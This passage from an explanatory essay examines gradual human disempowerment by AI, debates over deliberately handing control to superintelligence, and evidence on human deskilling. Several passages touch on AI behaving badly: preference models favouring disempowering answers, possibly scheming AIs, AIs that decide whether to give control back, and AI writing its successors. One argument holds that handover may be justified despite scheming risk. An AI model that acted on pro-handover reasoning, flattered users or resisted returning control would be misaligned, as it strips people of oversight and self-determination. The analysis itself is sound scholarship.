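In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) simulated how the steps might reinforce one another. In this account, AI systems that compete for attention keep officials busy with visible crises. The crises use up the money and analysts needed for long-term problems, human judgment starts to look slow and expensive, and officials delegate more. Eventually, human capacity to contest decisions falls so low that no institution would pay to rebuild it. The simulation reached that point in 15 to 20 years. Combining formal ways to challenge decisions with guaranteed attention for high-impact problems delayed it to 25 to 35 years but did not prevent it.

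The model's builder assumed that delegation weakens human capacity and that weaker capacity leads to more delegation, so the downward spiral is unsurprising and the figures are not forecasts. The simulation may still be useful for comparing remedies. Sahoo's preferred ones include protecting some budgets during crises and requiring people to deliberate about some major decisions themselves, even if that is slow.

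Better evidence would require a clearer idea of what to measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) makes this point about armed forces, where no formal framework yet clearly defines gradual disempowerment. An officer who accepts a targeting system's advice 95% of the time may have lost control or may simply have a good system. Following the same units for years could help tell the two apart, for example by recording whether officers still catch the system's errors.

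### Honest advisers

One objection is that AI itself would help people notice and deal with the problem. Suppose developers succeed at alignment, which here means making AI systems that do what their users want and tell them the truth. According to *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, leaders would then have extremely capable assistants warning them that their present course leads to disaster. Everyone else could have an AI representative to look after their political interests. The process would also be slow enough for people to study it as it happened, with better tools than they have today.

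In reply, *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* accepts that such representatives would help at the margin, but points out that people are not the only agents. It supposes, for illustration, that individuals have 60% of the world's agency, corporations 20% and states 20%. If each group's agency grew in proportion to the quality of its AI, personal assistants would help individuals keep their 60% only if they were at least as good as the AI used by corporations and states, which can usually afford better.

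Competition could also lead people to ignore good advice. Imagine two rival companies with equally honest AI advisers. The directors of one ask how to make their company as strong as possible. The directors of the other ask the same question but insist on staying in charge. If human directors slow a company down, the first company is likely to win, and its directors may no longer be running it, even though their adviser accurately warned them that this could happen. How often this happens depends on the disadvantage of keeping people in charge, which could be trivial in some industries and ruinous in others.

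People may not choose honest advisers. Sharma and colleagues found that users rated potentially disempowering conversations above average. They also tested a preference model, a program that scores a chatbot's possible answers so that developers can train the chatbot to give better ones. Developers had explicitly trained this model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, yet it sometimes scored the more disempowering response higher. A company that trains its chatbot on what pleases users today could therefore sell advisers that rarely give unwelcome warnings.

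This objection is strongest when the danger is visible and fixing it requires little sacrifice. An honest assistant could easily tell a town council that it had lost the only two employees who understood its water system. It would help one of the 1,000 firms much less, because the firm already knows that everyone would be better off if nobody delegated, and it still gains by delegating.

### Owners, voters and a few powerful people

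Another objection is that people would still own the machines and hold public office. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that wages may disappear, but argues that the income would then go to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems somehow earned wages, governments could tax most of that income and give it to people. Owners could also let AI run their businesses unsupervised and still collect the profits.

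On this view, the likely outcome is extreme inequality of power between people. In the notes, the author asks how competition could disempower the few dozen people who run the leading AI companies and the most powerful states, when they would have every reason to protect their position and the best advice available. The author guesses that all humans losing power despite successful alignment is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

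The example of the 1,000 firms supports part of this. If two giant firms replaced the thousand, each would bear half of the harm of 10 it caused, which would cancel its gain of 5 and leave it no reason to delegate. With three firms, each would bear about 3.33 and still come out ahead by delegating. But three firms can watch one another and punish a cheat the following year, which a thousand can't easily do. A few leaders could similarly agree to limit a race that was causing them all to lose control.

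Yet legal ownership protects people only while courts and police enforce it, and under the hypothesis AI systems would increasingly do the enforcing. Owners could also end up like Christiano's investors, with a lot of money and false beliefs about how it was being used. These replies are strongest if the AI is at least somewhat misaligned. If it reliably served its owners and told them the truth, it is hard to see how all of them would lose control.

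The objection therefore weakens the prediction that everyone loses control, but most people can take little comfort from it. A bus driver with no shares, no job and a vote that no longer matters has lost control whether a machine or a billionaire now has it. The difference may matter more to later generations, who would still have other people to bargain with or overthrow if a billionaire had control.

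### A slow and ordinary technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt that AI will spread fast enough or act independently enough for small delegations to add up to a loss of control. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare it to electricity and the internet. After researchers invent a better method, companies must turn it into products, and people and organisations must change how they work before the products make much difference. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors because owners had to redesign buildings and jobs around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades too, especially where mistakes are dangerous, and expect more and more human work to consist of directing and supervising it.

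They also reject the idea that people can control only machines less intelligent than themselves. Audits, monitoring, limits on access and automatic cut-offs can restrain a system without anyone having to outthink it. They argue that the market often rewards control, because a firm that can't control its AI will tend to lose money.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since said that "normal" doesn't mean AI's effects will be small or predictable. In November 2025 they published an article with Daniel Kokotajlo and other forecasters who expect much faster change. The two sides agreed that an AI able to do nearly everything people can do would not be a normal technology if it arrived and spread within a few years. They also agreed that, for now, AI should not make important decisions or control critical systems.

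Gradual disempowerment is slow anyway, so slower adoption would help only if people used the extra decades to set limits. Drago and Laine accept that regulation, unions, high costs and sceptical managers could all delay automation, but they expect competition to weaken much of this resistance. Adoption speed will probably also vary between fields, because mistakes are easier to undo in software than in a hospital.

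The claim that AI will stay a tool is a more direct challenge, because people who keep supervising it may never lose control. But Narayanan and Kapoor say their phrase is partly a recommendation about how people should treat AI, as well as a description of today's AI and a prediction about its near future. If firms keep people in charge only because law or custom requires it, the prediction depends on that law or custom surviving competition, and each of the 1,000 firms would ask for an exemption.

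### A society that reacts

When people lose work or status, some of them organise, and politicians, unions and companies respond. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers did the same in the early 1830s. Many accounts of drift towards AI control leave out such reactions. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues, among others, for describing feedback that makes the problem worse but not feedback that could slow it down. Jedlička expects AI to produce opposing camps too, made up of people whose livelihoods depend on it and people it has displaced.

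Predictions can also change what they predict. If a bank's customers believe that it will fail, they withdraw their money and may bring it down, even if it was sound. Jedlička suggests that expecting AI to take over could instead make a takeover less likely, by causing a backlash strong enough to redirect or stop AI development. This backlash is the "social singularity" of the title, and it could come before any of the machines that people fear. Jedlička also doubts that the European Union, China and the United States would all slide into the same loss of control, because their laws and politics are so different.

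This is a good reason to distrust any forecast of a smooth decline, but it leaves open who would win. Kulveit and colleagues briefly consider revolt and assume that AI-assisted security forces would contain it. Jedlička admits that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order for decades. A revolt could also begin only after a long period of gradual decline. By then, people might have lost much of the leverage that makes resistance work, since a strike does little harm to an employer who no longer needs the strikers.

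## Handing over control on purpose

A deliberate handover, unlike drift, gives people a single moment at which to object, because someone has to propose the end result. A town council thinking of letting an AI system set every future budget can debate the idea, reject it or attach conditions, such as a trial period or a limit on tax rises. It must also decide who is entitled to agree. A majority of councillors might be enough, or a majority of residents in a referendum, but the arrangement would also bind the people who voted against it and children not yet born.

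Conditions are easier to write than to enforce. If the council can in practice still cancel the arrangement when the system breaks the limit on tax rises, it has only delegated the budget. If it can't, the council depends on the system to respect the limit, or on a court that still has some power of its own.

Most people who discuss deliberate handover imagine giving authority over humanity's future to superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses human abilities. Many of them call this step "handoff".

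### Trusting an AI and letting it decide

In *Types of Handoff to AIs*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2026) distinguishes handing over trust from handing over decisions. People hand over trust when they rely on AI systems not to betray them, although the systems could. They hand over decisions when they let AI systems decide on their own, or practically on their own. Either can happen without the other. A government that let AI systems guard its networks and weapons would give them the means to seize both, so it would be handing over trust even if its ministers still made every decision. A city that let an AI set all its traffic lights would be handing over decisions, but it would need very little trust if engineers stood ready to disconnect the AI.

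Kokotajlo thinks that, as a first approximation, people should trust only AIs that are trustworthy. Handing over decisions is more complicated, because people might be confident that their AIs will tell the truth and obey orders and still be right not to put them in charge of everything. Krook's cautious car, for example, was honest about why it refused to drive to a birthday party in the rain, but it gave the friendship too little weight.

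One objection to the rule about trust, made in the discussion of Kokotajlo's post, is that handing over control could be a good idea even when there is a serious chance that the AIs are scheming, if the alternatives are worse. The discussion also includes the case of a president who makes every decision personally but bases them all on an AI's briefings, which looks like "decision handoff in disguise". Nobody would have voted for that arrangement, and the president might sincerely deny that it existed. A country could therefore publicly reject deliberate handover and still drift into much the same arrangement.

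Kokotajlo wants decision-makers to keep track of whether and when they are handing control to AI, and expects handover to become a heated political issue. Anyone who proposes a plan for managing advanced AI would then have to explain how it deals with handover.

### The case for AI rule

Scott Alexander, of the blog Astral Codex Ten, defended the idea of deliberately handing control to AI in his October 2026 essay "Against Against Handover". He distinguishes it from successionism, the belief that AI should replace humans as rulers of the Earth even at the expense of human interests. In handoverism, as Parekh (2026) summarises it in *AI: 'Handoverism'. Who Wants to Hand AI the Keys?*, people still put their own interests first but may find that aligned AIs in control serve those interests best. Alexander finds this plausible. Almost everyone in AI safety opposes successionism, though it has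 a few defenders, such as the essayist Ginevra Lily Davis, who calls humanity a "bootloader", the small program that starts a larger one.

Alexander treats the state as a service provider that people should judge by how well it keeps them safe and settles their disputes, and less by who or what runs it. One vote among tens of millions rarely changes anything, so an ordinary citizen might seem to lose little by replacing a poor provider with an excellent one. But customers of a water company can usually complain to a regulator, and a city can end the company's contract. A provider with lasting authority over everything would have no regulator above it, so its customers would have to rely on its good intentions.

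The essay describes five forms of AI rule, called Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. Some of the names come from older politics. Kemalism is the programme of Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, who founded modern Turkey, and the Turkish army removed elected governments several times in its name. A night-watchman state protects people from violence, theft and fraud and leaves them to arrange the rest. The human versions of these arrangements leave citizens with quite different amounts of control, so someone could accept one form of AI rule and find another intolerable. A president can lose the next election, while a guardian army like Turkey's lets politicians govern until it thinks they have gone too far.

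In *Handing over humanity*, the writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) says that Alexander seems to favour the last form, in which people build a godlike AI, satisfy themselves that it is fully aligned, and ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". The alignment check matters a great deal. Suppose that continued human control has a 60% chance of leading to a good future, an aligned AI has a 95% chance, and a misaligned AI has no chance. Handing over then offers better odds only if the AI is more than about 63% likely to be aligned (0.60 ÷ 0.95). For a pessimist who gives human control only a 30% chance, about 32% is enough. These numbers are invented, but they show why people who expect humans to do badly may support a handover despite serious doubts about the AI.

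In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that it is very important to hand most high-stakes decisions to AI, but only once the systems are aligned, coherent and well tested. They should also be able to reflect on moral philosophy and change their values as a result. An AI with fixed values would preserve whatever moral mistakes its makers had built into it. But people who approved an AI because they liked its values could not be sure they would like the ones it reached later.

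Other people accept handover without much enthusiasm. Teslo describes an employee of a large AI lab who did not prefer permanent human disempowerment but could see no other outcome once superintelligence existed, and thought disempowerment much better than everybody dying. Unlike Alexander's reasoning, which gives people grounds to choose a handover, the employee's only gives them grounds to tolerate one, and it would no longer hold if they could avoid building superintelligence.

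### Self-determination and consent

Teslo's main objection is that, even if the AI is kind and competent, people would become the "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilisation whose direction they no longer decided. She struggles to see what democracy would mean in such a world, or when most of humanity would have consented to it. She also finds no satisfying account of how people would remain useful to one another.

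The earlier calculation ignored this objection by valuing a good future under AI as highly as one under human control. Suppose someone values the future under AI only 70% as much because people would lose self-determination. If the chance of a good future under human control is still 60%, the AI would have to be about 90% likely to be aligned before handing over made sense (0.60 ÷ (0.95 × 0.70)). If they valued it less than 63% as much, even certainty that the AI was aligned would not justify handing over. Krook, who believes that nothing can adequately compensate for lost autonomy, would presumably refuse at any odds. People who agree about how an AI would behave could therefore still disagree about whether to put it in charge.

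A vote would answer only part of the objection about consent. People are born under laws they didn't choose, but they can usually amend them later. A lasting handover would take that power away from later generations, and even a large majority today could not consent on their behalf. A supporter might answer that refusing also binds later generations, who would have to live with whatever wars or diseases a superintelligence could have prevented.

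Teslo also doubts that people could ever establish that an AI was benevolent enough. If they can't, Alexander's condition is never met and his argument doesn't justify handing over control. But people under pressure, perhaps because a rival country is close behind, might declare the condition met too early.

Consent matters more if the people who favour handover are also building the systems. Parekh reports Teslo's estimate that 30% to 40% of the AI safety community outside the labs holds some version of this view, as does a higher share of people in core roles inside the labs. The estimate is an impression, not a survey result, based on conversations in San Francisco, where Teslo had moved only three weeks before publishing the essay. It also combines people who welcome handover with people who are resigned to it. Teslo also told *The New York Times* that some people who build AI would like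 an outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop on their own. If so, some people with far more influence over AI than most already believe that objecting is useless.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, challenged the sense of inevitability in a November 2026 essay, "The Silent Consensus". The title refers to what Ball sees as an unspoken agreement among people in AI safety that humanity will hand over control. Ball told the news site Axios that this is "an extraordinarily common view" in those circles, but that people there don't always think handing over control is good (Mills, 2026, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*). Jan Leike, a prominent alignment researcher, has publicly disavowed the supposed consensus.

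Ball argues that AI has displaced people more slowly than believers in handover expected, but admits that later evidence could prove him wrong. Any argument from the pace of change has this weakness, since displacement could still catch up with the forecasts. The argument is also more effective against people who are resigned to AI rule than against those who welcome it, because a delay of twenty years doesn't give them a reason to think AI rule would be bad for people.

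### The Axios report and Amodei's denial

The disagreement became a public quarrel on 25 November 2026, when Axios reported that the idea of surrendering some decision-making power to superintelligent AI was common inside Anthropic. The report cited people familiar with internal discussions, who said some employees had come to agree that people would safely pass authority to such systems instead of fighting to keep it, and that in many cases they ought to. It did not name these people or estimate how many employees agreed. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had often publicly advocated human control of AI, and that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

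Axios contrasted this with statements by two rivals. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had written on X that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said earlier in the month, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Neither named Anthropic, but Axios presented their remarks as aimed at what some people see as Amodei's worldview.

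The report also collected Amodei's earlier remarks. In February 2026 he said that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would really want to turn decisions over to AI. That month he also said democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. In 2024 he imagined AI systems leading research laboratories and giving orders to human scientists, and suggested a possible economy in which AI systems distributed resources to people. But he also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

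Amodei answered on X the same day. He denied believing that people should surrender their free will to AI and wrote that "it's absurd to suggest that I do", as Castro (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. He wanted AI to remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He distinguished letting AI govern people, which he opposes, from letting it carry out a task. His examples of tasks were driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software from start to finish, according to Mills's follow-up, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026). He said that giving AI more freedom in such work was clearly desirable in many cases and would save many lives.

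This distinction answers the charge that Amodei wants machines to rule, but some cases are hard to classify. An AI that allocates a country's hospital beds is doing a task, but it is also deciding whose operation comes first. It is even harder to classify an AI that writes the code for the next AI. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) notes that Claude already wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code in September and was speeding up the development of its successor. A company could automate that work one task at a time and end up with systems that nobody on its staff could check. Amodei accepted part of this concern, saying it might make sense to limit AI's ability to develop more powerful systems by itself.

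According to *The Straits Times*, Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks. His remarks about safety-critical decisions and laboratories fit fairly easily on the task side of his line. An economy in which AI systems decide what to reward people for is much closer to government, although Amodei offered it only as one possibility and said the rewards could come from human values.

Amodei also accused the rival executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", because they repeated slogans about human control without changing their products. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, agreed with him, according to *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will' to AI* (Constantin, 2026). Everyone in the quarrel had a commercial interest. Anthropic had gone public a week earlier, and Altman and Ball work for its main competitor.

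Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, considers it reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, and says that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. Williams also describes the view as mainstream among effective altruists, who have considerable influence at the company, but extremely unpopular with the general public. But the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds Amodei's denial consistent with all the public statements he knows of. The closest he found to a contrary statement was a 2023 slide, revealed during a lawsuit, that described Anthropic's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". He doubts that the slide went through full corporate approval.

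Mowshowitz relied on what Amodei has said publicly, while Williams also counted what Amodei's colleagues say and believe. A chief executive who opposes handover can run a company where many employees support it. In that case, the denial could be sincere, but outsiders could still learn little from it about how the company would behave once it had a superintelligence.

Some of the disagreement also came from the wording. Axios wrote of surrendering "some decision-making power", and critics of handover in its article warned of a slippery slope to forfeiting free will. Mowshowitz found this framing uncharitable, because people already give AI some decision-making power whenever they use a coding agent. A programmer who delegates a decision to an agent, but can stop it and restore the old files, gives up much less control than a society that gives a machine lasting authority over itself.

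### Whether critics have another plan

Mowshowitz does not want a handover either, but he argues that its critics offer no stable alternative. Every alternative he has seen either involves something worse or would soon collapse, except not building superintelligent AI. He thinks most AI companies know that handover is deeply unpopular, have no better solution, and talk vaguely about democracy in the hope that people and wiser AIs will find one.

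If every country promised to keep people in charge of its army and economy, the agreement might be unstable for the same reason that the thousand firms replaced their managers. Each country could gain an advantage by quietly breaking its promise. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" argues that although handover is easy to oppose in principle, betting on AI has predicted success so well that organisations with all sorts of original goals end up giving more of themselves to it.

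The computer scientist Boaz Barak proposes an alternative in which people keep control by using AI to monitor AI. Aligned systems would stay ahead of misaligned ones and use that lead to keep them too weak to endanger the world. Barak does not expect this to work on the present course, where he thinks people would quickly lose control. Mowshowitz praised the proposal but pointed out that it needs a cap on the speed of progress, and that Barak knows no good way to set or enforce one.

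Parekh prefers a future in which billions of AIs work for eight billion people and no single system is in charge. That would avoid the form of rule Alexander calls "God", but companies and states could still afford better AIs than individuals.

Mowshowitz's challenge depends on his own survey of the alternatives, and the lack of a good plan in December 2026 doesn't prove that none exists. He says it would be very good if someone found one. His exception also shares a problem with the plans he rejects, because each country would be tempted to break a promise not to build superintelligence. That promise might be easier to police, though, because inspectors might find a large data centre more easily than they could tell whether a president was merely repeating an AI's advice.

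A plan can also include both slowing AI development and handing control to AI. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that Kokotajlo's team at the AI Futures Project published in 2026, includes an agreement between the United States and China to slow AI development. Teslo calls the scenario the most concrete account of handover available. A slowdown could give people time to test the AIs they would later put in charge.

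The first handover may happen inside a company, when AI systems take over the research that produces their successors. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, has warned of this risk and wants governments to obtain reports on how much of this research companies have automated. Without such reports, the public would not know that anything had changed, so it could not consent or object.

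### What people would do afterwards

Supporters of handover have written much more about who should decide than about how people would spend their days. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), an interview about *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo and the host spent about 50 minutes on how the plan deals with loss of control and concentration of power. They covered unemployment, war between great powers and the misuse of AI in a single segment of under five minutes. The host's questions are only a rough guide to what the scenario contains, but these priorities are common in the debate.

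*AI 2040* cannot show what people would do if left to themselves. It is a proposal and not a prediction, as Rodriguez and Cox (2026) explain in their summary of the interview. Kokotajlo told Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that the scenario is deliberately a little optimistic and assumes that the government does what it recommends. Any contented citizens in that scenario would have a government that had prepared well for them.

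Many AI leaders borrow from fiction when they imagine a good outcome. Parekh mentions a survey of their spoken remarks in which one recurring reference is the Culture, the civilisation in Iain M. Banks's novels where benevolent AI "Minds" run everything and humans live well under their care. Another is the comparison with pets, as when Elon Musk said that people would be like pet Labradors to a superintelligence. Daily life would be very different in the two cases, since Banks's humans can pursue difficult projects while a Labrador mostly waits for someone to take it out, but neither the humans nor the pets set the direction of their society.

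*Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* predicts that people would be pretty busy even after handing over both trust and decisions to AIs, and rejects the idea that everyone could go on holiday. Its author expects this especially of those who now work on making superintelligence go well. They aren't representative of people in general, because they already have demanding work that they care about, and the transition would give them more of it. A bus driver whose route no longer needs a driver might have nothing comparable to do. Even for the specialists, being busy would not mean being in control. The author also expects that events could move wildly faster after a handover, which would make them harder for anyone to follow.

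More unusually, the post suggests that the AIs might give control back. They might finish a limited set of goals and return authority before the next phase began. Or they might find that going further would require becoming more capable or entering unfamiliar situations, and that they could not make themselves trustworthy under those conditions. AIs that knew they were misaligned might still be honest enough to step down for that reason. AIs might also notice harmful values spreading among AI systems and hand back control before adopting those values themselves.

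The Roman Republic had a similar arrangement with human rulers. In an emergency it appointed a dictator for at most six months, and for centuries dictators gave up the office on time. Then Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC. The early dictators later lived among senators and soldiers who could punish them, whereas a superintelligence might have no such reason to give up control. In each of the post's cases, the AIs decide whether to return control, and people can only hope that they will. By Sienicki and Sienicki's measures, people would have close to zero present influence but some chance of regaining it.

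That chance also depends on whether people could use the power if they got it back. According to the post, a return of control is likely enough that people shouldn't dismantle their own decision-making institutions in the meantime. Keeping them in name only would be fairly easy. A country could keep electing a parliament for thirty years while an AI made all the parliament's decisions. The parliament would be legally ready to resume governing at any time, even if none of its members had ever written a budget.

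## Whether people could take decisions back

According to the third premise, a parliament that let an AI write its budgets would eventually be unable to take the job back, because people lose judgment they don't use. Krook expects people to lose critical thinking, decision-making and even the ability to care for one another. Researchers have mostly tested narrower skills, such as finding polyps or fixing code, over periods of minutes to months.

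### Why checking may not preserve the skill

An organisation that hopes to keep control by having a person review its AI's decisions needs someone who can judge them, and people usually learn to do that by making such decisions themselves. A loan officer who has approved hundreds of loans and seen some of them fail can often tell when a business plan is too hopeful. A colleague who has only read an AI's recommendations might know the rules equally well and still miss the problem. Reviewing also gives practice in only part of the job, since the reviewer doesn't have to think up the options or choose between them under pressure. If people hand over the most demanding decisions first, they lose the practice that taught them the most.

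Good performance by the AI hides the loss of skill. As long as the loans are sound, nobody finds out whether the officer could have chosen them alone, and paying staff to practise looks wasteful. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI available, then alone again. Forecasts of their final scores based on the middle round were too high by 0.22 on the study's scale for people who had used the AI, and too low by 0.15 for the others. A manager who judges staff by their assisted work could easily overestimate what they can do alone.

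Still, people can judge a lot of work that they couldn't do themselves. Diners recognise a bad meal, and a council that can't write a budget could still replace the AI that writes its budgets with a rival system. The loss of skill matters most when results are slow or hard to see. A pension scheme may take thirty years to fail, so anyone who wants to overrule its AI manager before then has to understand the AI's reasoning.

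### Endoscopists with the AI switched off

The best-known field evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for spotting polyps in late 2021. The centres used the AI only on some days, so the researchers could compare examinations done without it before and after its introduction. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

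Lost skill is only one possible explanation. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no record of how long each inspection took. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that the doctors found as many advanced adenomas as before, which is hard to explain if they had lost skill. Even with the AI running, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than before the AI was introduced. Perhaps they had become less careful in those examinations too, or the later patients had fewer adenomas.

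If the AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have paid less attention without having forgotten anything. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused when working without it. A few weeks without the AI might have restored their attention, but the study didn't test this.

A Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before the AI period and 27.2% after it. Inexperienced doctors found one in 31.9% before, 39.5% with the AI and 36.3% after, but once the researchers allowed for differences between the doctors, the final figure was no real improvement on the first.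 The results for experienced doctors are still compatible with a fall of about five percentage points. The AI also hadn't improved their detection, so they may never have relied on it much.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, by Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, compared 4,712 examinations at a Japanese hospital over three years. Half were done with AI, and the study found no decline in those done without it. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, notes that the research team included developers of the system. But two longer studies have now found no loss, so the Polish result looks more like a warning than a general rule.

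### After the chatbot is gone

Randomised experiments can separate the effect of AI from other changes, but most are short. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave online participants about a dozen fraction problems. Some could get answers from a chatbot until the researchers removed it without warning for the last three problems. Former chatbot users solved 57% of those three, compared with 74% for people who had worked alone. However, the researchers had excluded anyone who solved too few of the earlier problems, and the chatbot had helped weaker participants solve enough to be included. When a second experiment selected people by what they could do before getting any help, the gap shrank, with former chatbot users solving 71% and the others 77%. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, the figures were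 76% for former chatbot users and 89% for the others.

The chatbot users also gave up more often. They skipped 20% of the final problems in the first experiment, compared with 11% for the others, and 8% compared with 1% in the third. The difference in the second experiment was not statistically significant.

People don't forget how to do fractions in ten minutes, so forgetting doesn't explain the result. Those who had worked alone had just had more practice, and those who had used AI may have been annoyed to lose its help. Pay didn't depend on correct answers, so participants lost no money by giving up. The test also came immediately, so the experiments can't show whether the effect would last until the next day. The effect doesn't always appear, either. In another randomised experiment, *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), earlier AI use did no harm to later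 work without it, and less educated participants did slightly better.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether people who use AI acquire a skill in the first place. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a package of ready-made code that none of them had used. Half could ask an AI assistant for help. That half was not significantly faster, and scored about 50% on a later quiz taken without AI, while the others scored about 67%. The gap was widest on debugging, or finding faults in code, a skill people need to supervise an AI that writes code. The group without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them.

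How people used the assistant seemed to affect their quiz scores. The four who had it write everything averaged 39%, while the seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65% and took just a few minutes longer. Both groups were tiny. Participants also chose their own methods, so those who asked only about concepts may have been better programmers or more curious. The experiment also can't show whether the others would have caught up after a week of using Trio at work.

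In a review of this research, *When AI performs, what remains?*, Riva, La Rocca and colleagues (2026) distinguish losing a skill from "never-skilling", or failing to acquire it during training. The difference showed up in a three-month trial with 133 patent lawyers. On a later task without AI, senior lawyers who had used AI in the trial did better than those who hadn't, but juniors showed no average gain. The juniors' scores were more often either poor or good, which suggests that the AI taught some of them and did the work for others (Yao, 2026, *When the Scaffold Stays On*). Three months with AI evidently didn't weaken the experts' skills, but it is less clear whether the juniors, who would have to take decisions back in thirty years, would become experts.

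### How airlines keep pilots in practice

Airline pilots have worked with extensive automation for decades. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 of them in a Boeing 747 simulator, varying how much of the automation they could use. Most could still control the aircraft by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising a failed instrument. The experiment had no scores from before the pilots began using automation, so it can't show how much skill they had lost. But it suggests that people can keep the physical skills a job requires and still struggle with the thinking.

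Failing to take over properly from an automated system can be fatal. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The crew stalled an aircraft they could have kept flying, and all 228 people on board died. In January 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allowed. A rule later that year required simulator practice in hand-flown departures and arrivals, in recovering from stalls and in flying without reliable speed readings. Airlines had until 2019 to comply. In 2016, however, a government inspector reported that the FAA was poorly placed to know how often pilots flew by hand.

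The rule applied to every American airline, so none could gain an advantage by skipping the practice. It also came after crashes that were hard to ignore. A finance ministry whose staff had forgotten how to set taxes might never have a comparable failure, particularly if its AI performed well. It would have to pay for practice without knowing whether anyone needed it.

### Learning from the machine

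Go players' skills improved rather than faded after machines overtook them. The program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016. In 2023, Minkyu Shin and co-authors used a superhuman program to grade more than 5.8 million moves that professionals had played between 1950 and 2021. The quality of play had changed little for decades, then rose clearly once such programs appeared. Players also tried more moves that nobody had played before, and those moves tended to be good. Some of the gain may come from memorising what the programs do.

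Tournament rules forbid Go players to consult a program during a game, so they study with the machine and then play without it. Yao makes a similar point about chess, where training with computers raised players' ratings by about 11 points a year, mostly among weaker players. Yao also followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website. Among ordinary users, signs of AI use during practice were associated with slightly slower improvement, but there was no clear link among those who also entered contests that ban AI. These contests may simply attract people who already use AI to learn. Officials who let AI make every decision don't have a similar reason to practise deciding alone.

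The design of AI tools can also help people keep their skills. Riva and colleagues describe an experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students in which an ordinary chatbot raised grades on practice problems by 48% but lowered grades by 17% on a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of solutions largely avoided the loss. In another experiment, students who had used ordinary AI tools scored higher on tests without them, and still did a week later. Loss of skill is therefore avoidable, at least over short periods, if someone wants the user to learn. Schools want that, but a bank that buys software to process loans faster has little reason to choose a version that makes its staff work through half the loans themselves.

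### A person's skill and an institution's

Nearly all these studies measured individuals. But the argument is about budgets, laws and wars, so it depends on institutions losing the ability to decide, and an institution can keep a skill that most of its members have lost. Suppose a finance ministry has 200 analysts and needs 20 who can write a budget without AI. If 160 analysts lose this skill but the other 40 practise it every year, the ministry can still take back control of the budget.

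The reverse is also possible. Suppose that all 200 keep their skills, but ten retire each year and their replacements learn only to review the AI's drafts. After 18 years the ministry has exactly 20 people who can do the job, and a year later it has too few, although nobody has forgotten how to do it. If the AI handed the budget back at that point, the ministry could not take it back.

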